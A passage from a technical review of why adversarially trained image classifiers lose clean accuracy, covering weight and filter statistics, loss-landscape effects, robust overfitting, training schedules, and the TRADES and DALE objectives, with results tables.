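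Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues likewise report that adversarial training produced many sparse layers, without giving figures. They wanted networks whose robustness a program could prove quickly, so they made the weights sparser still. On MNIST, adding $\ell_1$ regularisation and deleting weights below 0.001 lowered clean accuracy from 99.17% to 98.99%. They had chosen the strongest regularisation that did not hurt test accuracy, so the experiment shows only that an MNIST network can lose many weights with little loss of accuracy.

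Large networks show nearly the opposite pattern. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) compared the 3×3 filters of 71 robust networks from RobustBench with those of standard networks of the same designs. The robust networks had fewer sparse filters, defined as filters whose nine weights were all below 1% of the largest weight in the layer. Their filters were also more varied. A single pattern accounted for 67% of the variation among standard filters but only 39% among robust ones.

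Differences in layers, network size and measurement may explain much of this conflict. Gavrikov and Keuper report exceptions to the sparsity trend in the first layer and in the deepest layers of the CIFAR-10 networks, and the first layer is one of those in which Langenberg and colleagues saw weights become sparser. The networks also differ greatly in size. A large network trained normally on CIFAR-10 leaves many filters idle, and Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that adversarial training uses this spare capacity, but a layer of 20 neurons has little of it. Finally, the sparsity ratio measures how unevenly weight is distributed across a whole layer, while the filter count detects only filters that do almost nothing.

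If the change in filters caused the accuracy loss, the two should grow together. In the averages of Gavrikov and Keuper, they move in opposite directions. The divergence in the table measures how differently the filters of standard and robust networks are distributed, with 0 meaning no difference:

| Dataset | Filter divergence | Standard clean accuracy | Robust clean accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
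| CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 92.2% | 86.9% | 5.3 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 72.7% | 62.2% | 10.5 points |
| ImageNet | 0.01 | 78.5% | 60.7% | 17.8 points |

The comparison is rough, because the ImageNet networks had fewer filters and a smaller budget, and some of the robust networks had more training data than their standard counterparts. Even so, it makes the overall change in filters unlikely to be the main cause of the accuracy loss.

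The first layer is a more plausible source of the accuracy loss. In nearly all the robust CIFAR networks, many of its filters just compute a weighted sum of the colour channels. Such a filter, followed by a ReLU, acts as a threshold that removes small perturbations from parts of the picture, much like the thresholds Mądry and colleagues found in their MNIST network. A threshold may also remove faint but useful signals, like those Prach and Lampert's standard networks relied on. Gavrikov and Keuper did not replace the layer to test this.

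### Rank and robustness in recent work

Three papers from 2025 study the robustness of networks with low-rank or compressible weights, but not the loss of clean accuracy. In *Decomposed Trust* (2025), language models lost less accuracy under attack after low-rank factorisation, which replaces each weight matrix with a product of two thinner ones. The paper attributes this to factorisation removing small singular values and so lowering the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. Earlier theory links a low condition number to robustness.

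A low rank doesn't guarantee a low condition number, however. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that low-rank training left a layer of the image classifier VGG16 poorly conditioned until the training included a separate penalty on the condition number. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that raising the initial learning rate at first made networks more robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but the benefit quickly disappeared once the higher rate began to concentrate a layer's weight in a few rows of its matrix. Sparse and low-rank weights can therefore accompany more or less robustness, depending on how they arise.

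### Larger norms and more uniform filters

In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that adversarially trained networks had larger weights, although the linear argument might lead us to expect smaller ones. They trained 88 VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and multiplied together the Frobenius norms of each network's layers. This product was consistently larger after adversarial training, as was the product of the layers' (1,∞) norms. A layer's (1,∞) norm is normally defined as the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one unit.

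This is consistent with the finding of sparser weights, because tripling every weight triples the Frobenius norm and leaves the sparsity ratio unchanged. It is also consistent with the gradient penalty. A network can resist attacks by making its scores for the right and wrong classes differ by more than the attacker can shift them, and this may require larger weights.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues argue that the larger norms explain some of the accuracy loss. Their theory gives an upper limit on how much worse a network can do on new pictures than on its training set, and the limit grows with the product of the norms. On CIFAR-10, a standard and a robust VGG-19 both classified every clean training picture correctly, but the standard network got 10.45% of the clean test pictures wrong and the robust one got 26.34% wrong, so the robust network's extra errors are all failures to generalise. But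 the calculated limits exceed $10^9$, while an error rate can't exceed 100%, so the theory can't show how much of the 15.9-point difference comes from the norms.

They tested the idea by changing the weight decay, which shrinks weights during training. Stronger weight decay reduced the norms and narrowed the gap between training and test performance under attack. But it also raised the training error, so part of the narrowing may reflect worse training. At a weight decay of 0.009, the networks learned nothing. They don't report that clean test accuracy recovered.

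The norm measure for a robust network was about three times the value for standard training, even with the weight decay that made the measure smallest. Because the measure is a product over 11 to 19 layers, an average increase of only 6% to 11% per layer produces that difference. With weaker weight decay, the difference was greater.

Wei, Zhao and Li (2023), in *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters*, averaged the weights within each filter and plotted the distribution of the averages. In the early layers of ResNet-18, ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and WideResNet-34-8 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the averages clustered more tightly in robust networks than in standard ones. They reported this only in plots, without a numerical measure. This clustering is not a form of sparsity, since a filter with weights of 1 and −1 also has an average of zero.

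Wei and colleagues attribute the clustering to the gradient penalty, which changes every weight update. They conclude that a network with fixed weights will struggle to be both accurate and robust because it can't contain two different sets of weights, and they propose a network that switches weights according to the input. But a difference between two networks trained for different goals doesn't rule out a third set of weights that would make a network both accurate and robust.

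### Channels that are always active or redundant

*On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (Carletti, Terzi and Susto, 2022) examines activations instead of weights. Each channel of a convolutional layer maps how strongly one pattern is present at each position in the picture. The paper counts the channels in which at least 95% of the positions were active for every picture in the dataset. Robust networks had more of these channels, and in most cases the number rose with the training budget. This held for ResNets and a VGG16 across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, though the paper gives the counts only in plots.

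If a ReLU's input is positive for every picture, the ReLU does nothing. When this happens throughout a layer, the layers on either side collapse into a single linear operation:

$$W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x) = W_2 W_1 x$$

A network can compute complicated functions because its ReLUs switch on for some inputs and off for others. The more channels stay on whatever the input, the fewer of these functions it can represent.

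Carletti and colleagues also grouped channels whose activation maps had a cosine similarity above 0.95. They counted each group as one effective channel, so a layer with 64 active channels, 20 of which fall into five groups, has 49 effective ones. Robust networks had more redundant channels. Carletti and colleagues infer from both findings that adversarial training reduces a network's effective capacity, forcing it to rely on simple features such as colour. When they replaced every pixel of each CIFAR-10 picture with the picture's average colour, a standard ResNet-18 got 8.00% right, below the 10% expected from guessing, and one trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2 got 17.57%.

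The redundancy is compatible with Gavrikov and Keuper's finding that the filters behind different channels are closer to orthogonal in robust networks, because orthogonal filters can still give identical outputs. For example, if two inputs to a layer always have the same value, the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) respond identically.

The redundancy measure may also count some of the always-active channels a second time, because cosine similarity is high for any two channels whose values stay well above zero. For example, two channels that vary independently around a mean of 5, with a standard deviation of 1, have a similarity of about 0.96 and would count as redundant.

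Redundancy doesn't necessarily lower accuracy. Carletti and colleagues found more redundant channels in wide standard networks than in narrow ones, though wide networks are usually more accurate. They did not test whether changing the redundant or always-active channels restores accuracy. They found that retraining only the last layer on clean images usually raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, so the channels still hold useful information that the robust classifier doesn't use.

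Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues came closest to testing this. They added a penalty to adversarial training that makes ReLUs less likely to switch on or off when an attacker changes the image within the budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty lowered a small convolutional network's clean accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45% and its accuracy under PGD from 31.28% to 26.78%. At 2/255, clean accuracy fell from 64.64% to 61.12%, and on MNIST it fell by less than half a percentage point.

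Preventing ReLUs from switching can therefore lower accuracy, more so on harder tasks. But the penalty also favours ReLUs that stay off, and a ReLU that doesn't switch under small changes to an image may still be on for one image and off for another. Both networks had also undergone adversarial training, so the ten-point loss was in addition to any loss from that training.

### Layers that resemble one another

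Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, compared whole layers. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers treat the same pictures as similar. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ contain the centred activations of two layers on the same pictures, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

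The value is 1 if the layers arrange the pictures in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

In a standard WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10, the layers form blocks, and each layer resembles only the others in its block. In a robust network of the same design, the blocks nearly disappear, and even distant layers are alike. ResNet-50 networks trained on two small subsets of ImageNet showed the same contrast. Cianfarani and colleagues compared standard and robust networks directly and found little similarity between the layers of the two kinds of network.

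If many layers do nearly the same thing, the network may be wasting its depth. Raising the training budget or narrowing the network made distant layers more alike, which Cianfarani and colleagues take as a sign that a larger budget reduces capacity relative to the task. But making robust networks several times wider changed the similarity between layers only slightly, whereas widening the robust ResNet of Mądry and colleagues raised its clean accuracy by 7.9 points. A network can apparently recover substantial accuracy while its layers remain alike.

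Another limitation of CKA is that it barely changes when components that accuracy strongly depends on are removed, as shown in earlier work that Cianfarani and colleagues cite. They argue that this doesn't affect their use of CKA. They also suggest training layers to differ more from one another, but didn't try it.

### Measurements on transformers

Most of these measurements come from convolutional networks. In vision transformers, researchers can also measure how widely attention is spread, meaning how many other patches each patch draws information from. *PatchGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in images, reports that on brain scans, attention was spread more widely in the last layer of an adversarially trained vision transformer than in a standard one. In both networks, scans with more widely spread attention were harder to attack. Comparing groups of scans can't show whether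 spreading attention causes robustness, and it doesn't measure clean accuracy.

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, compared the features of the transformer ViT-B/16 before and after further training on altered ImageNet pictures. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, but the alterations were ordinary blur and noise, not perturbations chosen to fool the network. Training on strongly blurred pictures raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3% and left accuracy on unaltered ones almost unchanged. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to measure how similar the network's features were for each picture and its blurred version, and the distribution of these similarities was nearly the same before and after training. A transformer can therefore learn to cope with blur without changing its features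 much or losing accuracy, but worst-case perturbations may require larger changes.

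## How optimisation can hold a network at lower accuracy

Training may not find weights that make a network both accurate and robust, even if they exist. Gradient descent moves downhill on the loss from a random start, and the adversarial loss has a different shape from the ordinary one. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied how that shape changes as the perturbation budget grows.

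### Why a large budget makes the loss harder to minimise

They illustrate the problem with a classifier that has a single weight $\theta$ and sees a single input, $x = 1$, with the label −1. The ordinary loss is $\log(1+e^{\theta})$, which falls steadily as $\theta$ becomes more negative. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can add $\varepsilon|\theta|$ to the exponent:

$$g_\varepsilon(\theta) = \log\big(1 + e^{\,\theta + \varepsilon|\theta|}\big)$$

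This curve has a kink at $\theta = 0$, where the slope jumps from $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ to $(1+\varepsilon)/2$. With a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the two slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, so the loss still decreases as the weight becomes negative. With a budget of $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1, so the loss is lowest at zero, where the classifier gives both labels equal probability whatever the input. The larger budget lets the attacker flip the sign of the input, so any nonzero weight increases the loss.

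Liu and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers with $K$ classes. Above some perturbation budget, setting all the weights to zero minimises the adversarial loss, which is then $\log K$ on every input. This result comes from the objective rather than the optimisation, because a linear classifier's adversarial loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. The theorem doesn't extend to deep networks, whose loss isn't convex. But deep networks usually start training with weights close to zero, so Liu and colleagues tested how easily training moves away from that region.

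In one experiment, ResNet-18 networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with different adversarial budgets and tracked over their first 2,000 weight updates. With small budgets, the gradients were large, the weights moved quickly and the training error fell. With large budgets, the gradients were small and the network stayed on a plateau near its starting point.

Training can fail completely in narrow networks. If every ReLU in a layer outputs zero for every training image, the layers before it get no gradient and the layers after it get no information about the image, so the network can only give the same answer for all of them. Mądry and colleagues had attributed such constant answers to a lack of capacity. But Liu and colleagues point out that people have made small robust networks by removing weights from large ones, so good weights can exist at sizes where direct training doesn't find them.

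Near the end of training the trouble is the opposite one, gradients that stay too large. When the weights change slightly, the worst-case perturbation can jump to a quite different one, and the gradient jumps with it. Suppose the gradient of the ordinary loss changes by at most $L_{\theta\theta}$ per unit of change in the weights and $L_{\theta x}$ per unit of change in the input. Then for two sets of weights

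$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

The first term vanishes as the two sets of weights approach each other, but the second remains because two perturbations within the budget can be as far as $2\varepsilon$ apart. The usual guarantee that gradient descent settles where the gradient is zero therefore no longer holds.

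In the last 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, gradients were almost zero under ordinary training, but under adversarial training they were larger for larger perturbation budgets. The loss surface was also more curved for larger budgets, as measured by the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Moving the weights in the most curved direction sharply raised the robust error and changed the adversarial examples, while moving them in a random direction had little effect on either.

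All this shows that adversarial training is a harder optimisation problem, but not how much that difficulty lowers clean accuracy. One way to find out is to make the problem easier and see whether clean accuracy improves.

### Raising the budget gradually

Liu and colleagues start training with a budget of zero and raise it to its target over a warm-up period, either linearly or along a cosine curve. The table shows results for the linear schedule. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy under any single attack they tried, including several versions of PGD and Square Attack.

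| Network and dataset | Budget during training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST (0.4) | constant | 98.44% | 80.42% |
| | raised gradually | 98.94% | 82.95% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 (8/255) | constant | 71.75% | 41.35% |
| | raised gradually | 76.44% | 41.61% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (8/255) | constant | 81.38% | 42.74% |
| | raised gradually | 81.45% | 44.31% |

The VGG network recovered 4.7 points of clean accuracy without losing robustness, so optimisation had been limiting its accuracy. The ResNet-18's clean accuracy hardly changed. VGG networks lack the shortcut connections that make ResNets easier to train, which may be why they benefit more from the warm-up. If so, the warm-up mostly fixes a training difficulty that better designs already avoid. Even with the warm-up, the VGG was five points less accurate than the ResNet.

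Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, independently tested the same kind of warm-up. On a ResNet-18, increasing the budget over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs (passes through the training set) raised clean accuracy from 82.52% to at most 82.78%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.51% to between 48.17% and 48.48%. Pang and colleagues tested the most robust version of the network from each run, while Liu and colleagues tested the final one. This difference may explain why only Liu and colleagues found that warm-up made the ResNet more robust.

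Liu and colleagues also restarted the schedule twice during training and combined the predictions of the three saved networks. This raised the ResNet-18's robust accuracy to 49.32% but lowered its clean accuracy to 79.74%. Most of the change came from combining networks, since combining three trained with a constant budget gave 49.02% robust accuracy and 79.00% clean accuracy. Comparing three networks with a single ResNet-18 also isn't fair, because they have three times as many parameters.

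In tests by Pang and colleagues, a small change to batch normalisation raised clean accuracy more than the warm-up did. Batch normalisation rescales each channel of a layer using a mean and variance, taken either from the current batch of pictures or from a running average over many batches. Using the running average while generating the attacks raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points across six network designs and changed AutoAttack accuracy by between −0.34 and +0.24 points. This setting, which few papers discuss, may therefore account for roughly a point of the accuracy gap in many experiments.

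### Robust overfitting

Training for too long causes a different problem, which the WideResNet in the reweighting experiments also showed. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, call it robust overfitting. The loss on attacked training pictures keeps falling, but after a certain point the network gets worse at attacked test pictures. On CIFAR-10 the turning point came shortly after the first reduction of the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. The table compares each network at its most robust with the same network at the end of training, under PGD:

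| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, at best robustness | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell by almost seven points or more. Robust overfitting therefore can't explain the low clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 networks, and stopping early to avoid it lowers their clean accuracy by about half a point. On ImageNet, both accuracies dropped sharply, but Rice and colleagues had continued training a robust network that was already fully trained, and the results fluctuated a lot (clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points over the last five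 epochs). Clean accuracy also fell on CIFAR-100 with an $\ell_2$ budget, from 62.5% to 60.1%.

Stronger weight decay and two common ways of altering the training images worked no better than stopping early. Wider networks also overfitted, although their best robust accuracy was higher. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched almost all the more elaborate methods published by then. A new method can look more robust than plain adversarial training just because the comparison network was trained for too long. It can also look more accurate on clean images just because its own network was trained for longer.

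*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* links robust overfitting to sharp minima, where a small change in the weights greatly raises the loss. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that after 200 epochs a ResNet-18 withstood attacks on 84% of the training pictures but only 43% of the test pictures. Until its most robust point, at epoch 103, the loss surface around the weights was flat and the gap between training and test robustness was small. Afterwards the surface became sharper and the gap widened. The proposed remedy attacks the weights as well as the pictures:

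$$\min_{w}\; \max_{v}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L(w+v,\; x_i+\delta_i,\; y_i)$$

where $v$ is a change to the weights, limited in each layer to a fixed fraction of that layer's norm. One training step goes as follows:

1. Generate adversarial pictures for the current weights.
2. Shift the weights in the direction that most increases the average loss on these pictures, within the limit.
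3. Compute the gradient at the shifted weights.
4. Undo the shift and update the original weights with that gradient.

This training favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, and the paper reports higher robustness for several training methods. The limit on $v$ is relative because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change an absolute measure of flatness without changing the network's output. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, designed measures that such rescaling doesn't affect and found that flatness drops during robust overfitting.

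Flatness alone isn't enough to make a network robust on test pictures. The early-stopped network in the weight perturbation paper had the flattest surface of those compared but not the highest test robustness, because it had reached only 60% robustness on the training pictures. A flatter adversarial loss doesn't imply better clean accuracy either. Early stopping selects flatter weights, yet on CIFAR-10 it left Rice and colleagues' network slightly less accurate on clean pictures than training to the end. The perturbed objective also has no separate term for clean pictures, so there is little reason to expect it to close the accuracy gap by itself.

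### Whether early training does lasting damage

Sharpness describes the network at the end of training, but the cause of the lower accuracy might arise much earlier. To explain why robust networks contain predictive features that their final layer doesn't use, Carletti and colleagues suggest that the attacker is too weak at the start of training to produce informative examples. This may irreversibly bias the network towards solutions that aren't the best for robust classification. They did not test the idea.

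Training first on blurred pictures can also leave a network less accurate, even after further training on normal ones. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, shrank CIFAR-10 pictures to 8×8 pixels and enlarged them again, which destroys the fine detail. They trained a network on these pictures, then on normal ones for another 160 epochs. If the blurred phase lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one trained only on normal pictures, and its error was up to three times as high. Forty epochs of blur did the most harm around epoch 30 and little or none late in training.

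Achille and colleagues measured how strongly a network's output depends on the weights of each layer. A normally trained network relied mostly on its middle layers. A network first trained for a long time on blurred pictures relied on its upper layers, and its middle layers stayed underdeveloped even after it was trained on sharp pictures.

But Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, found that much of this damage is reversible. Pawlak reproduced the effect with a ResNet-18 whose learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch. After 140 epochs of degraded pictures, the rate had fallen to about 0.0014, so the network had to relearn with very small steps. Resetting the rate to 0.1 when training switched to normal pictures greatly reduced the loss of accuracy. In a related experiment whose first phase used only 1,000 normal pictures, the reset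 removed the loss entirely.

Achille and colleagues ruled out the learning rate as an explanation because the damage also appeared when they kept the rate constant. But their constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of their usual starting rate. A network trained only in small steps may have the same difficulty relearning, so the two results are compatible.

Neither study used adversarial training. Blurred and adversarial pictures both discourage a network from relying on fine detail, but blur removes the detail, while a perturbation leaves most of it in place and makes it misleading. The harm depends heavily on the type of change. Achille and colleagues found no lasting harm from training first on upside-down pictures or with permuted labels, and less harm from pure noise than from blur, so we can't use the size of the blur effect to predict what early adversarial training does.

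The blurred phase also ended long before the test, whereas ordinary adversarial training continues to the end, so its low clean accuracy can be explained without a critical period. The more useful lesson is that when a network fails to recover after a change in its training data, the learning rate may be too low.

### Switching between clean and adversarial training

If early adversarial training is harmful, starting with clean pictures should help. Gupta, Dube and Verma tried this in 2020 in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, mainly to save computation. They also tested a finished robust network on adversarial examples generated for its weights at earlier epochs. It classified those from the first epochs almost as well as clean pictures. This only partly fits the premise of Carletti and colleagues that early attacks are uninformative, because the same examples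 may well have fooled the network when they were generated.

Gupta and colleagues then trained networks on clean pictures first and switched to adversarial training later, a method they call delayed adversarial training. Robust accuracy here is under ten-step PGD at 8/255:

| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy, adversarial throughout | Clean accuracy, delayed | Robust accuracy, adversarial throughout | Robust accuracy, delayed |
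|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 86.8% | 87.9% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 75.2% | 74.4% | 41.0% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 73.8% | 72.8% | 37.0% | 40.4% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 44.2% | 46.6% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 44.7% | 46.7% | 14.2% | 14.2% |

Three of the five networks gained 1 to 2.5 points of clean accuracy without losing robustness, and the other two lost about a point. Any damage from the early adversarial phase is evidently small compared with the accuracy gap. The baselines are also weak. Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 82.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, nearly nine points more than the ResNet-18 baseline here. With early stopping, the delayed WideResNet reached 87.9% clean and 53.6% robust accuracy, while Rice and colleagues got 86.1% and 56.8% from plain adversarial training of the same design.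 The delayed network may simply be at a different point on the trade-off curve.

Switching the WideResNet to adversarial training at epoch 55, 65, 75 or 85 worked well, but switching at epoch 102 or 120 hurt both clean and robust accuracy. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a fully converged clean network is a bad starting point. However, the learning rate had dropped at epoch 100, so the late switches also began at a low learning rate, which is the problem Pawlak's reset corrects.

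*Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that conclusion. Its method starts from a network trained on clean images, and both clean and robust accuracy were lower without this initialisation. The clean network also guides later training, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of the starting weights. Other methods start from an accurate network and update only selected layers.

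Switching from adversarial to clean training tests more directly whether adversarial training permanently lowers clean accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained two convolutional networks from the EfficientNet family on adversarial ImageNet pictures for 175 epochs, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and then on clean pictures. The smaller network, EfficientNet-B3, ended at 81.5% clean accuracy, compared with 78.2% for adversarial training throughout and 81.7% for ordinary training. The larger EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.8%, 0.3 points above ordinary training.

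Even a long adversarial start therefore did almost no lasting harm to clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues wanted better recognition of clean images and didn't report robust accuracy after the switch. Further training on clean data usually erodes robustness, so we can't count this as recovering accuracy without losing robustness. The result also doesn't settle Carletti and colleagues' claim, which was about finding the best robust solution.

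None of these experiments separates the effect of training order from that of the learning rate. An experiment to do so would train otherwise identical networks in two phases, each using either clean or adversarial pictures. The first phase would last 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 epochs, and the second would be the same length for every network. Each combination would run twice, once with the learning rate continuing to fall and once with it reset at the switch. Because the differences are likely to be only a point or two, each run would need several random starts. The final measurements would be clean accuracy and robust accuracy under an adaptive attack, for a version of each network chosen on held-out pictures to avoid robust overfitting.

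The runs that end with adversarial training would test the conjecture. If the networks that started on clean pictures finish more accurate and at least as robust, even with the reset, then early adversarial training does lasting damage. If their advantage appears only without the reset, the low learning rate is the cause, and a better schedule should recover the accuracy. If they have no advantage in either case, the order of training hardly matters at these budgets. The runs that end with clean training would show how much robustness a network still has once its clean accuracy has returned.

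## Changing what adversarial training asks of the network

A better training schedule can only bring a network closer to the minimum of its loss, and even at that minimum the network may lose clean accuracy. The loss function used by Mądry and colleagues has no separate term for unmodified pictures, so an obvious change is to add one. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) did this with a method called TRADES, which most later work uses as a baseline.

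### Clean error and boundary error

A classifier can fail on an attacked picture in two ways. Either it already gets the unmodified picture wrong, or it gets that picture right but the attacker can push it across the decision boundary. No picture falls into both groups, so the error rates add up exactly:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{clean}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{boundary}}$$

Zhang and colleagues show how reducing clean error can conflict with reducing boundary error. In their example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label switches every $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows every switch has no clean error, but every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a switch, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% clean error and no boundary error.

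Gradient descent can't minimise error rates directly, because they don't change smoothly with the weights. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the robust error made of smooth losses, and TRADES minimises a version of it that works for many classes:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[ -\ln p_\theta(y \mid x) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x+\delta)\big) \Big]$$

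The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean picture. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's predicted probabilities for the clean picture and for the attacked one, which is zero when the two predictions are identical. This second term doesn't involve the label, so the attack during training searches for the change that moves the prediction furthest from the clean prediction. The search has to start from a little random noise because the divergence is at its minimum on the clean picture, where its gradient is zero.

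The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the terms. (Zhang and colleagues write it as $1/\lambda$.) For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255 and a 20-step PGD attack, they report:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

### How the TRADES loss gives up accuracy

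A two-class example shows why a large $\beta$ costs accuracy even though the loss has a clean term. Take $\beta = 6$, a common setting, and suppose that the attacker can bring the probability of the correct class down to 0.6 and that training can't change this. If the network gives the correct class a probability $q$ on the clean picture, the loss is

$$-\ln q + 6\left[q \ln\frac{q}{0.6} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.4}\right]$$

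At $q = 0.9$ the cross-entropy is 0.11 and the weighted divergence is 1.36, for a total of about 1.46. At $q = 0.7$ the cross-entropy rises to 0.36, but the weighted divergence drops to 0.13 and the total to 0.49. The network can therefore cut its loss by two thirds by becoming less confident about the clean picture. The total is lowest at $q \approx 0.66$.

A probability of 0.66 still gives a correct answer. But if the attacker can bring the probability down to 0.3, the loss is lowest at $q \approx 0.40$, which is a wrong answer on the clean picture. The loss is 1.66 at $q = 0.6$, where the answer is correct, and 1.05 at $q = 0.4$, where it is wrong. With $\beta = 1$, the minimum moves up to about 0.66 and the clean answer is correct again.

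Holding the attacked probability fixed is a simplification, because the divergence term is also meant to push that probability up towards the clean one, and does. Where the attacked probability rises enough, clean accuracy doesn't suffer, so the clean errors should come from pictures the network can't learn to classify correctly under attack.

TRADES at first seemed to improve on plain adversarial training. With $\beta = 1$, Zhang and colleagues' WideResNet-34-10 reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 87.30% and 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack. With $\beta = 6$ it reached 84.92% and 56.61%. But *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported 86.82% and 52.87% for plain adversarial training of the same architecture, also under 20-step PGD, which is almost exactly on the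 straight line between the two TRADES results. TRADES makes it easy to adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy, but these figures give little reason to think that it shifts the trade-off curve.

### Fixing the clean loss in advance

Nobody knows before training what accuracy a given $\beta$ will produce. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, instead choose an acceptable clean loss $\rho$ and look for the most robust network within that limit:

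$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] \le \rho$$

To solve this, they add the clean loss to the robust loss with a weight $\nu$ that changes during training. Their algorithm, DALE, repeats these operations:

1. Attack a batch of pictures with gradient steps like those of PGD, adding random noise at each step.
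2. Update the network's weights to reduce the robust loss plus $\nu$ times the clean loss.
3. Raise $\nu$ if the clean loss on the training data is above $\rho$ and lower it otherwise, but never below zero.

They prove that some solution nearly meets the limit on new pictures too, provided that the network can represent enough functions, that some network meets the limit, and that both losses are about the same on training data and new data. The last condition is doubtful for the robust loss, because robust overfitting is a large difference between that loss on training data and on new data.

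Robey and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, again with 20-step PGD. They also ran DALE with $\nu$ held constant, to see whether adjusting it matters:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| DALE, $\rho = 0.5$ | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, $\rho = 0.8$ | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, $\rho = 1.0$ | 82.1% | 51.7% |
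| DALE, constant $\nu = 0.1$ | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| DALE, constant $\nu = 0.2$ | 86.8% | 49.3% |
| DALE, constant $\nu = 1.0$ | 84.5% | 45.8% |

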